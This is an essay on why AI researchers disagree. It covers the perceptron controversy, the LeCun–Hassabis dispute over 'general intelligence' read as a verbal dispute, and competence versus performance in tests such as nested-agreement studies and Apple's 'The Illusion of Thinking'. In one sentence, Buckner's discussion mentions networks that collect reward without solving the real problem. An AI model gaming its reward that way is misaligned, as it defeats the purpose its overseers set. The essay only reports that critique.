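*Why do scientists disagree?* distinguishes causes in the experts themselves, such as personal interests and the habits of their discipline, from real uncertainty in the world, and notes that several causes can operate at once. In the social version of the view, the evidence is still incomplete and people's beliefs still differ, but careers, funding and group loyalty keep those beliefs from changing. Each side accuses the other of this. One of Cremer's pessimists called the expectation of continued progress "blind faith unsupported by facts". *Neurons Spike Back*, a social history of AI, describes how the symbolic camp long "mocked and ostracized" neural network research.

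The best-documented case is the dispute over the perceptron, an early neural network that Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran interviewed many of the participants for *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), which examines how the dispute closed in the late 1960s and reopened twenty years later. By "closed" he means that the field came to treat one side's interpretation as settled.

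#### What Minsky and Papert proved

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what such networks can compute. A simple example gives the flavour of it. A perceptron unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose the unit has two inputs and should switch on when exactly one of them is on. With weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold t, it has to meet four conditions:

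- Neither input is on, so the unit stays off: 0 ≤ t
- Only the first is on, so the unit switches on: w₁ > t
- Only the second is on, so the unit switches on: w₂ > t
- Both are on, so the unit stays off: w₁ + w₂ ≤ t

The second and third conditions make w₁ + w₂ greater than 2t. Since t is zero or more, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ is also greater than t. This contradicts the fourth condition, so no choice of weights will work.

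An extra layer removes the problem. One unit can detect when at least one input is on, another can detect when both are on, and the output unit can switch on when only the first of these units is on. But researchers in the 1960s had no good method for training networks with several adjustable layers. Minsky and Papert analysed perceptrons with a single adjustable layer in detail. They offered only "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" about multilayer perceptrons, and described confirming or rejecting that judgement as an important research problem.

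Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in a 1970 review that the single-layer machine was "not at all what a Perceptron enthusiast would consider a typical Perceptron". He thought the potential of larger perceptrons was still mostly unexplored. The main disagreement was about how much the proofs implied for neural networks in general. Olazaran calls this "interpretative flexibility", meaning that people can in principle always interpret the same evidence in more than one way.

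#### How the controversy closed and reopened

Block's argument made little difference, which Olazaran attributes to how few researchers were left to support it. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had moved to signal processing. The group at the Stanford Research Institute had lost its neural network funding in 1966 and switched to robotics within symbolic AI. Rosenblatt had support from the US Office of Naval Research, but its grants were typically $40,000 to $50,000, while the defence agency ARPA, which had chosen symbolic AI, could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

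The symbolic camp had money, students and privileged access to computers. Minsky and Papert were open about being motivated partly by funding, since perceptrons were diverting money and effort into work they considered misleading. In 1976 Newell and Herbert Simon cited the absence of specific competing hypotheses as evidence for the symbolic approach. That argument is weak if the main competitor was missing partly because it had lost its funding. In *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran (1996) argues that the rise of symbolic AI as an institution produced the "official" reading of Minsky and Papert's book, that neural networks were a dead end.

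The controversy reopened in the 1980s. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train networks with several layers. About 1,500 people attended a neural network conference in San Diego the following year. DARPA commissioned a study that led to a proposal for a $390 million programme. The agency eventually approved $33 million. Minsky and Papert renewed their criticism in 1988, but this time few accepted their conclusion that nothing had changed.

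#### How much of this was social

Olazaran argues that the winning side's technical superiority resulted from the first closure and so could not have caused it, and that nothing in Minsky and Papert's criticism was intrinsically more rational than the defence. His own evidence suggests a more moderate conclusion. Neural network researchers knew by the mid-1960s that single-layer machines were too limited, and had tried and failed to train larger ones. Marshall Yovits, who had been responsible for Rosenblatt's funding at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that "the means of implementation were not there" and that a large machine would have been pointless.

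A commenter on *The Perceptron Controversy* similarly argues that neural networks would have needed an unaffordable amount of silicon then. Funders could thus have had good reasons to stop paying for perceptrons. But the evidence didn't justify the much broader conclusion that all neural networks were a dead end, and Olazaran's social explanation of that conclusion is more convincing. Papert later said that AI's "universalism" had led people to treat the book as proof that neural nets were universally bad, though he admitted, in The Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*, that he was not a neutral observer.

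### Observations that could separate the two explanations

Persistence alone doesn't show loyalty to a camp. Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022), in *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, treat the use of neural networks to model the brain as a long-term programme, and question the value of arguing over its successes and failures. A researcher who stays with such a programme after a bad result may be making a sensible bet on later results. If employees of AI companies tend to be optimistic about AI, that doesn't prove much either, because optimists may be more likely to apply for the jobs.

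The order of events is more informative. Beliefs that depend on evidence should change after an important result, regardless of who funds the research, while beliefs that depend on funding and status should change when those do. The history of the perceptron offers some support for both explanations. DARPA's large programme came after backpropagation had succeeded, which favours the scientific explanation. But Paul Werbos had developed a similar algorithm in the 1970s and met considerable resistance when he wanted to apply it to neural networks, so a good technical idea was not enough by itself. The group that made backpropagation famous had also received money from the Office of Naval Research before anyone knew whether its work would succeed.

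Surveys could extend the same reasoning to living researchers. Michael and colleagues found that 82% of academics thought private companies had too much influence on the field, compared with 58% of people in industry. Because the question is about the companies themselves, self-interest could easily explain the gap. A better test would be to ask people who move between universities and companies what they expect from scaling, before and after the move. If their expectations changed only after they moved, this would suggest social pressure, although they might also have learned something from their new colleagues.

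The same survey found that 61% of respondents in the United States thought a text-trained model could understand language, against 31% in Europe. Researchers in both places can read the same papers, so missing evidence alone doesn't explain the gap. It could come from different scientific traditions, different definitions of "understand" or loyalty to local colleagues. A follow-up survey that defined "understand" would show how much of the gap came from differing definitions. Another could ask both groups to predict a specific result, then check whether their views moved in the same direction once it was known, as the optimist's and pessimist's did in the calculation above.

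Cremer suggested something similar for the wider dispute. Pessimists would set tasks that would make them more optimistic if solved, and optimists would try to solve them with deep learning. If the optimists succeeded and the pessimists changed their estimates, the disagreement had been about evidence. If the pessimists set harder tasks instead, outsiders might suspect them of loyalty to their side, but the pessimists could have discovered that a system can pass the original task without the ability they had in mind. To help outsiders tell the difference, the pessimists would have to write down beforehand which shortcuts would invalidate a success. Cremer expected some disagreement to remain even then, because experts also differ about what intelligence is. Structured debates, covered in a later section, have also revealed differences in worldview.

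## The view that the dispute is about words

Experts who disagree about what intelligence is may accept the same facts about every actual machine and only describe them in different words. If so, no experiment will settle their disagreement. Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, notes that if a dispute is merely verbal, the right response seems to be to declare it over. But people who are tired of an argument can call it verbal even when it isn't, so there needs to be a test for whether a dispute is verbal.

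### Banning the contested word

William James gave a well-known example of a verbal dispute. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel moves around the trunk, always keeping the tree between them, and people disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "go round" means being north, east, south and then west of the squirrel, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it, because the squirrel faces him the whole time. Distinguishing the two meanings settles the dispute.

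In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises only because the parties disagree about what a word means. If they also disagree about something else, the dispute is partly verbal. The same sentence can start a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a substantive one between another, depending on what else they agree about.

An obvious remedy is to ask both sides for definitions, but people often can't define the words they use. Chalmers therefore proposes a test that doesn't need definitions:

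1. Ban the contested word, along with its synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the parties still disagree about and that is part of the original dispute.
3. If there is one, argue about that sentence instead. If there isn't, the dispute was probably verbal.

"Part of" has a fairly precise meaning here. If the parties came to agree that the new sentence was true, they would, if reasonable, also agree that the original was true, and the same holds for false. This condition excludes side issues. People arguing over whether a defendant is a murderer can drop the word "murderer" and still disagree about whether he used the knife, whereas those arguing over whether Pluto is a planet may find that they agree on all the astronomical facts once they stop using the word "planet".

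### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that people think they are general but are highly specialised, and that they are terrible at chess compared with machines. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis called brains "extremely general" and marvelled that people had invented chess, science and the 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors answered with a position paper, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder,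 Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which blames much of the wider argument about AGI on terminology.

To apply the test, ban "general", "universal", "specialised" and "AGI". The table restates the main claims without them.

| Claim | LeCun | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|
| No finite system can do well at every possible task | Agrees | Agrees |
| People can quickly learn a wide range of tasks | Agrees | Agrees |
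| With enough time, memory and data, a brain could learn anything computable | Doubts it, and thinks it beside the point | Agrees, as an approximation |
| One system that handles many tasks can match systems that each handle one | Doubts it, unless separate parts do separate tasks | Took no clear position |

Both men accept the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no learning method works best on every problem. Marcus's network, trained to copy binary numbers but shown only even ones, helps show why. If every possible rule were equally likely, 1110 would be as good a response to 1111 as 1111. Copying is the obvious rule only to someone who expects simple rules, and a learner that expects them will do badly on problems where the rule is not simple.

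Goldfeder and colleagues add that people can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions. This is true of any learner. Ten yes-or-no inputs can occur in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. A function assigns a yes or a no to each combination, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible functions, or about 1 followed by 308 zeros. Almost none of these functions has a pattern, so the only way to learn most of them is to memorise all 1,024 answers. A system's failure to do so is therefore very weak evidence of how many useful tasks it can learn.

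The claim that no system can learn everything is compatible with the claim that some systems can learn very many things. LeCun relied on the first claim when he denied that general intelligence exists, and Hassabis relied largely on the second when he said that it does. Their dispute over whether it exists was therefore mostly about words.

The chess example doesn't change this. Both sides know that computers beat Magnus Carlsen, the best human player, but his losses show how well people play chess, not how many things they can learn. The journalist George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), treats skill and generality as separate dimensions. He describes a pocket calculator as superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models as general but barely articulate. LeCun's side could reply that a learner who never gets good at a task hasn't really adapted to it.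 They would then have to say how well a learner must perform to count as having adapted, which is partly another question about words.

The disagreement over Hassabis's claim about brains is real. He bases the claim on the Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any calculation any computer can. He thinks brains and large AI models are approximate Turing machines, so in theory they could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues consider this far from obvious. They add that even if it were true, people with limited time and memory would still handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Settling the disagreement in Hassabis's favour therefore wouldn't change their answer to the original question, so it doesn't meet Chalmers's condition for being part of the dispute. Hassabis's argument also doesn't explain how a machine that can run any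 program would find the right one, which is the hard part of learning.

An engineering question remains, which is whether one broad system can match systems that each do a single task. Goldfeder and colleagues expect an AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry to be worse at proteins than a system devoted to them. Training on several tasks can help when the tasks share a structure but hurt when they compete for the same capacity. The paper allows an exception for systems that divide the work internally, such as by routing each query to a different part of the network. That exception is so broad that a single large model could satisfy both men. A fair test would compare one broad system with a set of single-task systems that had the same total budget, and both sides would have to agree beforehand how to count a broad system that divides its work internally.

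They also differ about how far current methods will go, though less than their tone suggests. LeCun called predictions of AGI within a year or two "completely delusional" and said that language models wouldn't lead to it. Fortune (2026) reported in January that he and Hassabis had separately told audiences at Davos that such models were not a path to human-level intelligence. But it quotes Hassabis as saying only that today's systems were "nowhere near" that level. They could be far from it and still be on a path to it, so some of this agreement may itself be verbal. In a later comparison, The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*, LeCun suggests that current language models aren't intelligent at all, because intelligence means solving new problems without prior training.

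LeCun expects machines eventually to surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent. A commenter on *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* argues that a more reasonable version of his position would be just a complaint about the term "AGI". That seems right about the term, but it leaves out his disagreement with much of the industry over which methods will produce such machines and how soon.

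### A target that blurs as people approach it

Researchers used "AGI" for two decades before its ambiguity caused this much trouble. In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving offered the explanation that a vague target looks precise from far away, and people notice the ambiguity only when they get close. The forum post *Disagreement on AGI Suggests It's Near* makes a similar argument, using a trip to New York as an analogy. People who live far away can easily agree to go and buy plane tickets. As the trip gets closer, they discover that they haven't agreed whether they meant the state or the city, Brooklyn or Broadway, or which show to see.

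The policy researcher Helen Toner, writing in 2026, likewise calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. People coined the term in the early 2000s to contrast with programs that did one thing, such as filtering spam. No system was close to meeting any definition of AGI then, so nobody had to say which one they meant. Now AI abilities are very uneven, and a system may meet one definition long before it meets another.

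This is a good explanation of how a term can stop being useful without anyone having misused it. The forum post also concludes from the disagreement that AGI must be close, which is much less convincing. One commenter replies that people disagree heavily about what the second coming will look like, and that this hardly shows it is near. An idea can be vague whether or not the thing it describes is close. Disagreement is evidence that AGI is close only if it grew because real systems began to meet some definitions and not others. Toner gives some reason to think this has happened, since serious people now say that AGI has arrived while others put it a decade or more away. Even then, the disagreement shows only that AI has begun to meet some definitions, and the most demanding ones could still be a long way off.

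Toner's remedy amounts to the elimination test. She advises people who think AGI will transform the world to name the milestone they have in mind, such as AI that fully automates AI research, AI that is as adaptable as a person, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. Two forecasters whose dates for "AGI" are twenty years apart might agree on when every milestone will be reached.

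### Why definitions may not end the argument

That remedy works only if people are willing to give up the word. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, argued that for some concepts people will refuse, and that their refusal needn't come from confusion or bad faith. One of his examples is democracy. Some people think it mainly means that voters can remove a government, others that every citizen has an equal chance of office, and others that citizens continually take part in politics. Distinguishing these meanings doesn't end the argument, because each side thinks its own meaning is the proper one.

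Gallie imagines a championship in a game like skittles, with no points and no judges. The champions are whichever team plays the game best. One team perfects speed and another perfects direction, and each has supporters who try to win over everyone else. They all admire the same original style of play, but they value different features of it, and no general rule can decide between them. He gives five defining conditions for such a concept:

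- It credits someone or something with a valued achievement.
- The achievement has several parts.
- People can reasonably rank those parts in different orders.
- The achievement can change with circumstances in ways that nobody can predict.
- Each side knows that others contest its use of the word, and has some appreciation of their criteria.

AGI fits Gallie's initial conditions for an essentially contested concept fairly well. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart find that definitions of AGI rest on diverse and incompatible values and assumptions. But Gallie added two conditions to separate essentially contested concepts from confused ones. Everyone who uses the concept must accept the authority of an original example, and their competition must plausibly help sustain or develop what that example achieved.

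AGI does poorly on both. The natural candidate for the original example is the human mind, but Goldfeder and colleagues deny that human intelligence is general "in any meaningful way". They also say the term has made debate more confusing and polarised, and Toner thinks the gaps between definitions are damaging people's ability to think together. By Gallie's standard, LeCun and Hassabis were closer to using a confused word than a contested one. The engineering question that remained after the elimination test also resembles the scientific questions Gallie contrasted with contested concepts, because researchers have accepted methods for choosing between the answers.

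However, confusion doesn't explain why LeCun and his colleagues would write a whole paper about the word. Plunkett and Sundell (2013) offer a better explanation in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*. They argue that people can mean different things by a word and still genuinely disagree, because they are negotiating how best to use it. They call this *metalinguistic negotiation*, and the people involved may not realise they are doing it.

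Their discussion starts from a party where everyone can see how tall the physicist Richard Feynman is. A visitor asks what counts as tall in this country, and someone answers, "Feynman is tall." The visitor learns how people use the word, but nothing new about Feynman's height. If another guest says that Feynman isn't tall, the two guests disagree about the word "tall", although both sentences seem to be about Feynman. A fact about local usage may settle that disagreement. In a negotiation, however, each speaker argues for the usage they think people *should* adopt. Chalmers understands the argument about Pluto as a negotiation, in which astronomers knew what was out there and were deciding what the word "planet" ought to cover.

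Goldfeder and colleagues openly negotiate over which term the field should use. To the objection that their complaint is only semantic, they answer that semantics are extremely important when a field is defining its end goal. They propose replacing AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", meaning a system that can adapt to outdo people at anything people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns something new. They argue that this goal favours world models, which predict how a situation will change and are central to LeCun's own research. A field that adopted the new term might therefore find his approach more attractive. DeepMind has good reason to defend "AGI", because the term describes its ambitions. The stakes are high because, according to Musser, the idea of AGI has steered trillions of dollars in investment.

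The new term may not end the argument either, because Goldfeder and colleagues don't define "useful", and people could negotiate over that word instead. Marques argues in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that negotiation over words is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. For example, LeCun and Hassabis could still disagree about what is worth building if they both stopped saying "AGI".

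### Whether the camps are incommensurable

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn described a more serious obstacle in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He argued that rival schools can be *incommensurable*, meaning they have no common measure for comparing their theories. They work on different problems, accept different things as solutions, and use the same words in different ways. One of his examples is a dispute around 1800 between the chemists Joseph Proust and Claude Louis Berthollet. Proust held that every compound contains its elements in fixed proportions. Berthollet pointed to substances such as alloys, whose proportions vary. Proust classed these as mixtures, not compounds, so Berthollet's measurements couldn't refute him.

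The argument over whether AlphaGo was a triumph of deep learning or of hybrid systems is somewhat like this. In most other respects, the strong version of Kuhn's idea fits AI badly, because the camps share tasks and scores. Both Marcus and GPT-2's admirers count the model's answer to the frog question as wrong. The camps can also translate each other's vocabulary, as Marcus did in Montreal with Bengio's named variables.

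The two sides disagree more about which scores matter. LeCun and his co-authors would rather measure learning speed than performance on a fixed list of tasks. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to take in the entire internet. An admirer of current models can accept every measurement of how much data they use and still care more about what the models can do once trained. This is closer to Kuhn's later view that scientists share values such as accuracy, simplicity and scope but weight them differently. Experiments can't determine how much weight each value should get, but people can at least understand why they disagree.

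### Disputes that survive clarification

The main objection to this view is that some disputes survive every attempt to clarify the words. Chalmers gives morality as an example. Two people may agree on every other fact about an action and still disagree about whether it was right. If they can't say "right", they will ask whether the person *ought* to have done it, and if they can't say "ought", they will soon have no words left to state the disagreement. The same happens when people argue about whether mice are conscious. Chalmers calls these *bedrock disputes*. They are substantive, but the concepts involved are so basic that nobody can restate the issue in simpler terms.

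This weakens the test, because failing to restate a dispute no longer proves that it was empty. Anyone who can't say what they are arguing about could claim to have reached a bedrock concept. Chalmers replies that this claim is rarely plausible. For example, if two people agree on everything else about a vehicle, they can't have a deep disagreement about whether it is a car. But he relies partly on intuition to decide which concepts are basic, and he admits that he has no conclusive argument against philosophers who think none are.

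Clarification is still useful because it shows which disputes remain and what could settle them. In the 2022 survey of language researchers, for example, some who denied that a text-trained model could "understand" language may have doubted that it would ever answer certain questions correctly. A better model could change their minds. Others may have meant that it would have no conscious experience, and they could accept every test result without changing their minds. Toner's list of replacements for "AGI" also includes both kinds of question. Researchers can check whether an AI system has automated AI research, but they may agree about everything a system does and still disagree about whether it has become conscious, which is also on her list.

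## The view that tests cannot separate what a system can do from what it did

Two researchers can agree on what a word means, choose a test together, accept its result and still disagree about what the result shows. If a model fails, one may conclude that it lacks the ability, and the other that the test prevented it from showing the ability. If the model passes, the second may accept the result as evidence of the ability, while the first suspects that the model passed without it. On this view, debates about deep learning stall because researchers are arguing about what a system can do, and a test shows only what it did on one occasion.

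### Competence and performance

In 1965, Chomsky distinguished *competence*, what a system is able to do, from *performance*, what it does under particular conditions. People who know English well still make slips when they are tired, and most struggle to follow "The rat that the cat that the dog chased bit died". That sentence follows the same rule as "The rat that the cat bit died", so linguists usually attribute the difficulty to readers' limited memory rather than a gap in their grammar.

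Psychologists who study children face the same difficulty. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) gives the example of infants aged six to nine months, who look towards an object when they hear its name but can't yet talk. A test that required them to say the word would miss what they know.

Passing a test can also make a system seem more capable than it is. When researchers asked GPT-4, a 2023 model, to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 but 17% of the time if the answer was 29. Ku and colleagues suggest this is because 30 appears more often than 29 in ordinary text. Anyone who had tested only lists of 30 letters would have concluded that GPT-4 could count.

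Millière describes a similar case. Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-old children at recognising that a character in a story holds a false belief. Tomer Ullman then changed small details, for example by making a mislabelled bag transparent so the character could see inside, and the model answered incorrectly.

### What a fair comparison requires

The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that people who compare humans with machines had neglected Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance. A network that mislabels an image no person would get wrong may have learned something quite unlike human vision, or it may face a limit that has little to do with what it has learned. Firestone called for "species-fair" comparisons, in which researchers can give machines human limits, give people machine limits, or choose a different task for each that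 draws on the same ability.

Showing a pedestrian detector and a human driver the same thousand images wouldn't give them the same task. The detector, an example from *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, has only the skills its training gave it, but it never tires. The driver can't set aside a lifetime's knowledge of how pedestrians behave.

In 2021, the philosopher Cameron Buckner argued that critics of neural networks show a *comparative bias*, because they hold machines to standards that people also fail to meet. He was responding to complaints that the networks need too much data, break easily, can't be understood, and find ways to collect reward without solving the real problem. A critic might, for example, contrast the millions of images a network needs with the few examples from which a child learns to recognise a new animal, but leave out the child's earlier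 years of looking at things.

Buckner's charge can show that a comparison between people and networks is unfair, but it can't show that a network has the ability in question, because a brittle network is still brittle even if people are brittle too.

### Nested sentences

The best-documented reversal concerns sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red". The verb "holds" has to agree with "man", and "are" with "keys". One pair sits inside the other, so the reader has to remember that "keys" is plural while matching "man" with "holds". Many linguists regard this kind of nesting as a hallmark of human language.

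Yair Lakretz and others first compared people and networks on such sentences in Italian, in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020). They used recurrent networks, an older design that reads one word at a time and updates a running memory. They switched off units in 20 of these networks and found that very few of the 1,300 units in each carried information about singular and plural over a long gap. Switching off fewer than four reduced the networks to guessing when a plural subject was followed by a singular noun. They therefore predicted, correctly, that a network could keep track of one long-distance pair but not two at once. When the two subjects differed in number, the main network they tested did worse than chance on the inner verb, because it usually made that verb agree with the main subject.

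The human participants were 61 psychology students in Milan. They saw sentences one word at a time, two words a second, and pressed a key when they noticed a mistake. Each judged 540 sentences over two sessions. Every session began with 40 practice sentences, and the students learned after each answer whether they had been right. On the hardest inner verbs they did only just better than chance (p = 0.028, so guessing would produce a result that good about 3% of the time).

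Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, then tested four sizes of GPT-2, a transformer, the design behind nearly all later language models. They used English sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red", and counted an answer as correct if the model gave "holds" a higher probability than "hold". On shorter sentences, without a phrase like "near the cabinets", the models made almost no mistakes on this inner verb. Adding the phrase pushed all four below chance in one condition, where a singular inner subject stood between two plural nouns, as "man" does in the example. The team concluded that transformers shared the older networks' weakness.

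Andrew Lampinen noticed that the students had received instructions, practice and feedback, while GPT-2 had received only the sentence. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), also by Millière, reports that Lampinen made the comparison more equal by giving Chinchilla, a later transformer, several example sentences before each test item. Chinchilla did better than the students even in the hardest conditions. He also reanalysed the students' answers. Even after their training, they seemed to perform near chance the first few times they met the difficult structures.

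The examples probably made much of the difference between Chinchilla's results and GPT-2's. Chinchilla was also a much larger model, which might explain some of the improvement, but GPT-3 was far larger than GPT-2 too and had failed the same condition without examples. The examples may have brought out an ability that Chinchilla already had, or taught it a pattern on the spot. The same doubt applies to the students, who had 80 practice sentences.

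Lampinen's result undermines the phrase "unlike humans" but leaves the Italian finding about recurrent networks largely intact. The researchers behind that finding identified a bottleneck inside the network and used it to predict where the network would fail. This is better evidence of a real limit than a low score, because it explains the failure regardless of how anyone ran the test.

### How the question can hide the ability

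Hu and Frank tested whether needlessly demanding questions lower weaker models' scores more than stronger models' scores. They tested four abilities in 13 openly available models with between 1 billion and 70 billion weights, using two versions of the test for each ability. The more demanding version also required something that had little to do with the ability.

For grammar, the demanding version showed a model two sentences, such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs", and asked it to answer 1 or 2. The simpler version checked which sentence the model gave a higher probability. In one reasoning problem, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The model had to produce the price of the coat in the demanding version, but in the simpler one it only had to give the right answer, $1.50, a higher probability than the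 tempting wrong one.

Models generally did better on the simpler versions, and the gap was larger for smaller models. The effect of size on the gap was statistically significant for analogies, word prediction and grammar, but not for problems like the one about the coat. Hu and Frank found a similar pattern when they tested one model on analogies and word prediction at ten points during its training: the ability showed up earlier on the simpler versions. So when an ability seems to appear suddenly in larger models, this may partly be because they cope better with the question.

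Their result doesn't settle which version of the test is right. Vittoria Dentella and colleagues had asked GPT-3 directly whether sentences were grammatical and found low accuracy and a tendency to say yes. Hu and others instead compared the probabilities assigned to sentences from the same material and found nearly perfect scores on most constructions. One exception was nested sentences, on which people were also close to chance. Dentella's side, like Hu's, appealed to fairness. They objected that the comparison was unfair to people because nobody can read such probabilities from a human brain, and that people judge whether a sentence is grammatical without comparing it with another.

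### "The Illusion of Thinking"

The same argument reached newspapers in June 2025, when six researchers at Apple published a study of reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave the models four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step:

- *Tower of Hanoi:* Move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
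- *River Crossing:* Take pairs of actors and agents across a river in a small boat, without leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there.
- *Checker Jumping:* Swap two rows of counters by sliding and jumping.
- *Blocks World:* Rearrange stacks of blocks.

Shojaee and colleagues ran each puzzle 25 times at each size on models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew, then collapsed to almost zero. In Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Near the collapse, the models also wrote shorter reasoning, although they were well below their output limits. Giving them the algorithm for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop general problem-solving abilities.

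Within days, Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which he wrote largely with the AI model Claude Opus, that the experiment was at fault. He made three main objections. Long solutions to Tower of Hanoi could exceed the amount of text a model can produce. The models had also failed River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, which have no solution. And when he asked several models for a short program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves, they nearly always succeeded, though he admitted that he had run few trials.

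Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper, dropping the impossible crossings and the towers above 12 disks. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) retested two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. Together, the two teams checked several of the proposed excuses.

| Proposed cause of the failures | What should follow | What the researchers found |
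|---|---|---|
| The solution was too long to write | Towers fail at about 12 or 13 disks | They failed from 7 or 8, and with 8 disks the first wrong move came at about move 40 of 255 |
| The model gave up on long answers | Asking for a few moves at a time helps | Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed at around 8 disks |
| Random choices between likely words caused slips | Removing the randomness delays the collapse | DeepSeek-R1 collapsed at 8 disks instead of 9 |
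| Some crossings were impossible | Models do well on possible ones | Gemini 2.5 Pro solved crossings with 100 pairs, but struggled with 4 or 5 pairs and a boat for three |

The 100-pair result is less impressive than it looks because the boat held four, so one pair could stay on board and ferry the others over one pair at a time, repeating the same two steps. The small crossings are better evidence because their solutions are too short for length to explain a failure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with crossings of that size, which suggests a weakness in particular models rather than in the whole approach.

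Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offered another explanation for the towers. They proposed that a model's handling of each item is slightly off, and that these small errors add up until one tips the model into a wrong answer. In one simple case, their formula for accuracy becomes:

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r × c²))

Here c is the length of the task and r is a small noise rate. If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400. Each extra disk roughly doubles the length of a Tower of Hanoi solution, so three more disks would cut a model's accuracy from 98% to about 6% at the same noise rate. This could also explain why supplying the algorithm didn't help, since the errors would come from carrying it out. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks and three models with about 200,000 prompts. It generally fitted well,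 though it deviated in some cases and failed completely in one.

In November 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* reported a solution to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes just over a million moves. The researchers split the job into single moves and had copies of a model vote on each one. The model and the voting software produced the solution together, so it shows that engineers can correct the model's errors, but not that the model had stopped making them.

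All these models are now out of date. Current models write and run their own code, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The 2025 collapse evidently didn't reflect a general limit on work with many steps, though success at such tasks doesn't show how many disks a current model could move without using a program.

### The experimenters' regress

The sociologist Harry Collins described the underlying problem in *Changing Order* (1985). Around 1970 the physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting gravitational waves (ripples in space) with large aluminium bars. Other physicists built detectors and found nothing. To decide who was right, they needed to know which detectors worked. A working detector is one that gives the right result, but the right result depends on whether such strong waves are reaching the Earth, and physicists need a working detector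 to find that out. Collins called this circle the *experimenters' regress*. It doesn't arise when success has an independent sign, as when someone who builds a powerful laser can see whether it burns through things.

Tests of machine abilities can be circular in the same way. Systems should pass a test of planning if they can plan and fail it if they can't, but to check that the test works, researchers must already know which systems can plan. Hu and Frank face a version of this problem when they treat the simpler question as the purer measure, and they acknowledge that their idea of an extra demand is informal.

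Physicists partly solved this problem by calibrating their detectors. They fed in pulses of known energy and checked whether the instruments registered them. The philosopher Allan Franklin thinks such checks gave good reasons to reject Weber's claim, while Collins objects that they assume the artificial pulses resemble real waves. Calibrating a test of AI requires a similar assumption, that a machine with an ability would show it in roughly the way a person does. Still, even simple calibration would have helped Apple's researchers. They could have run an ordinary search program, which would have found no solution to the six-pair crossing, and tested volunteers to see how many people can write out 255 moves without a mistake.

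### Rules to fix before the test

The distinction between competence and performance has an obvious danger. If every failure counts as mere performance, no result can ever show that a system lacks an ability. Critics have a matching defence, since they can put every success down to memorised answers. A few rules, agreed beforehand, would make both defences harder to use:

- *Define the system.* The two sides should decide whether it includes code, other tools or several copies of a model. Lawsen and Apple's researchers never agreed on this. He counted a correct program as a solution, and they replied that a maths teacher who sets integrals by hand already has software that can do them.
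- *Try the test on known cases.* These should include people who have the ability and simple programs that use only the suspected shortcut.
- *Match the help.* If people get practice and feedback, models should get something comparable.
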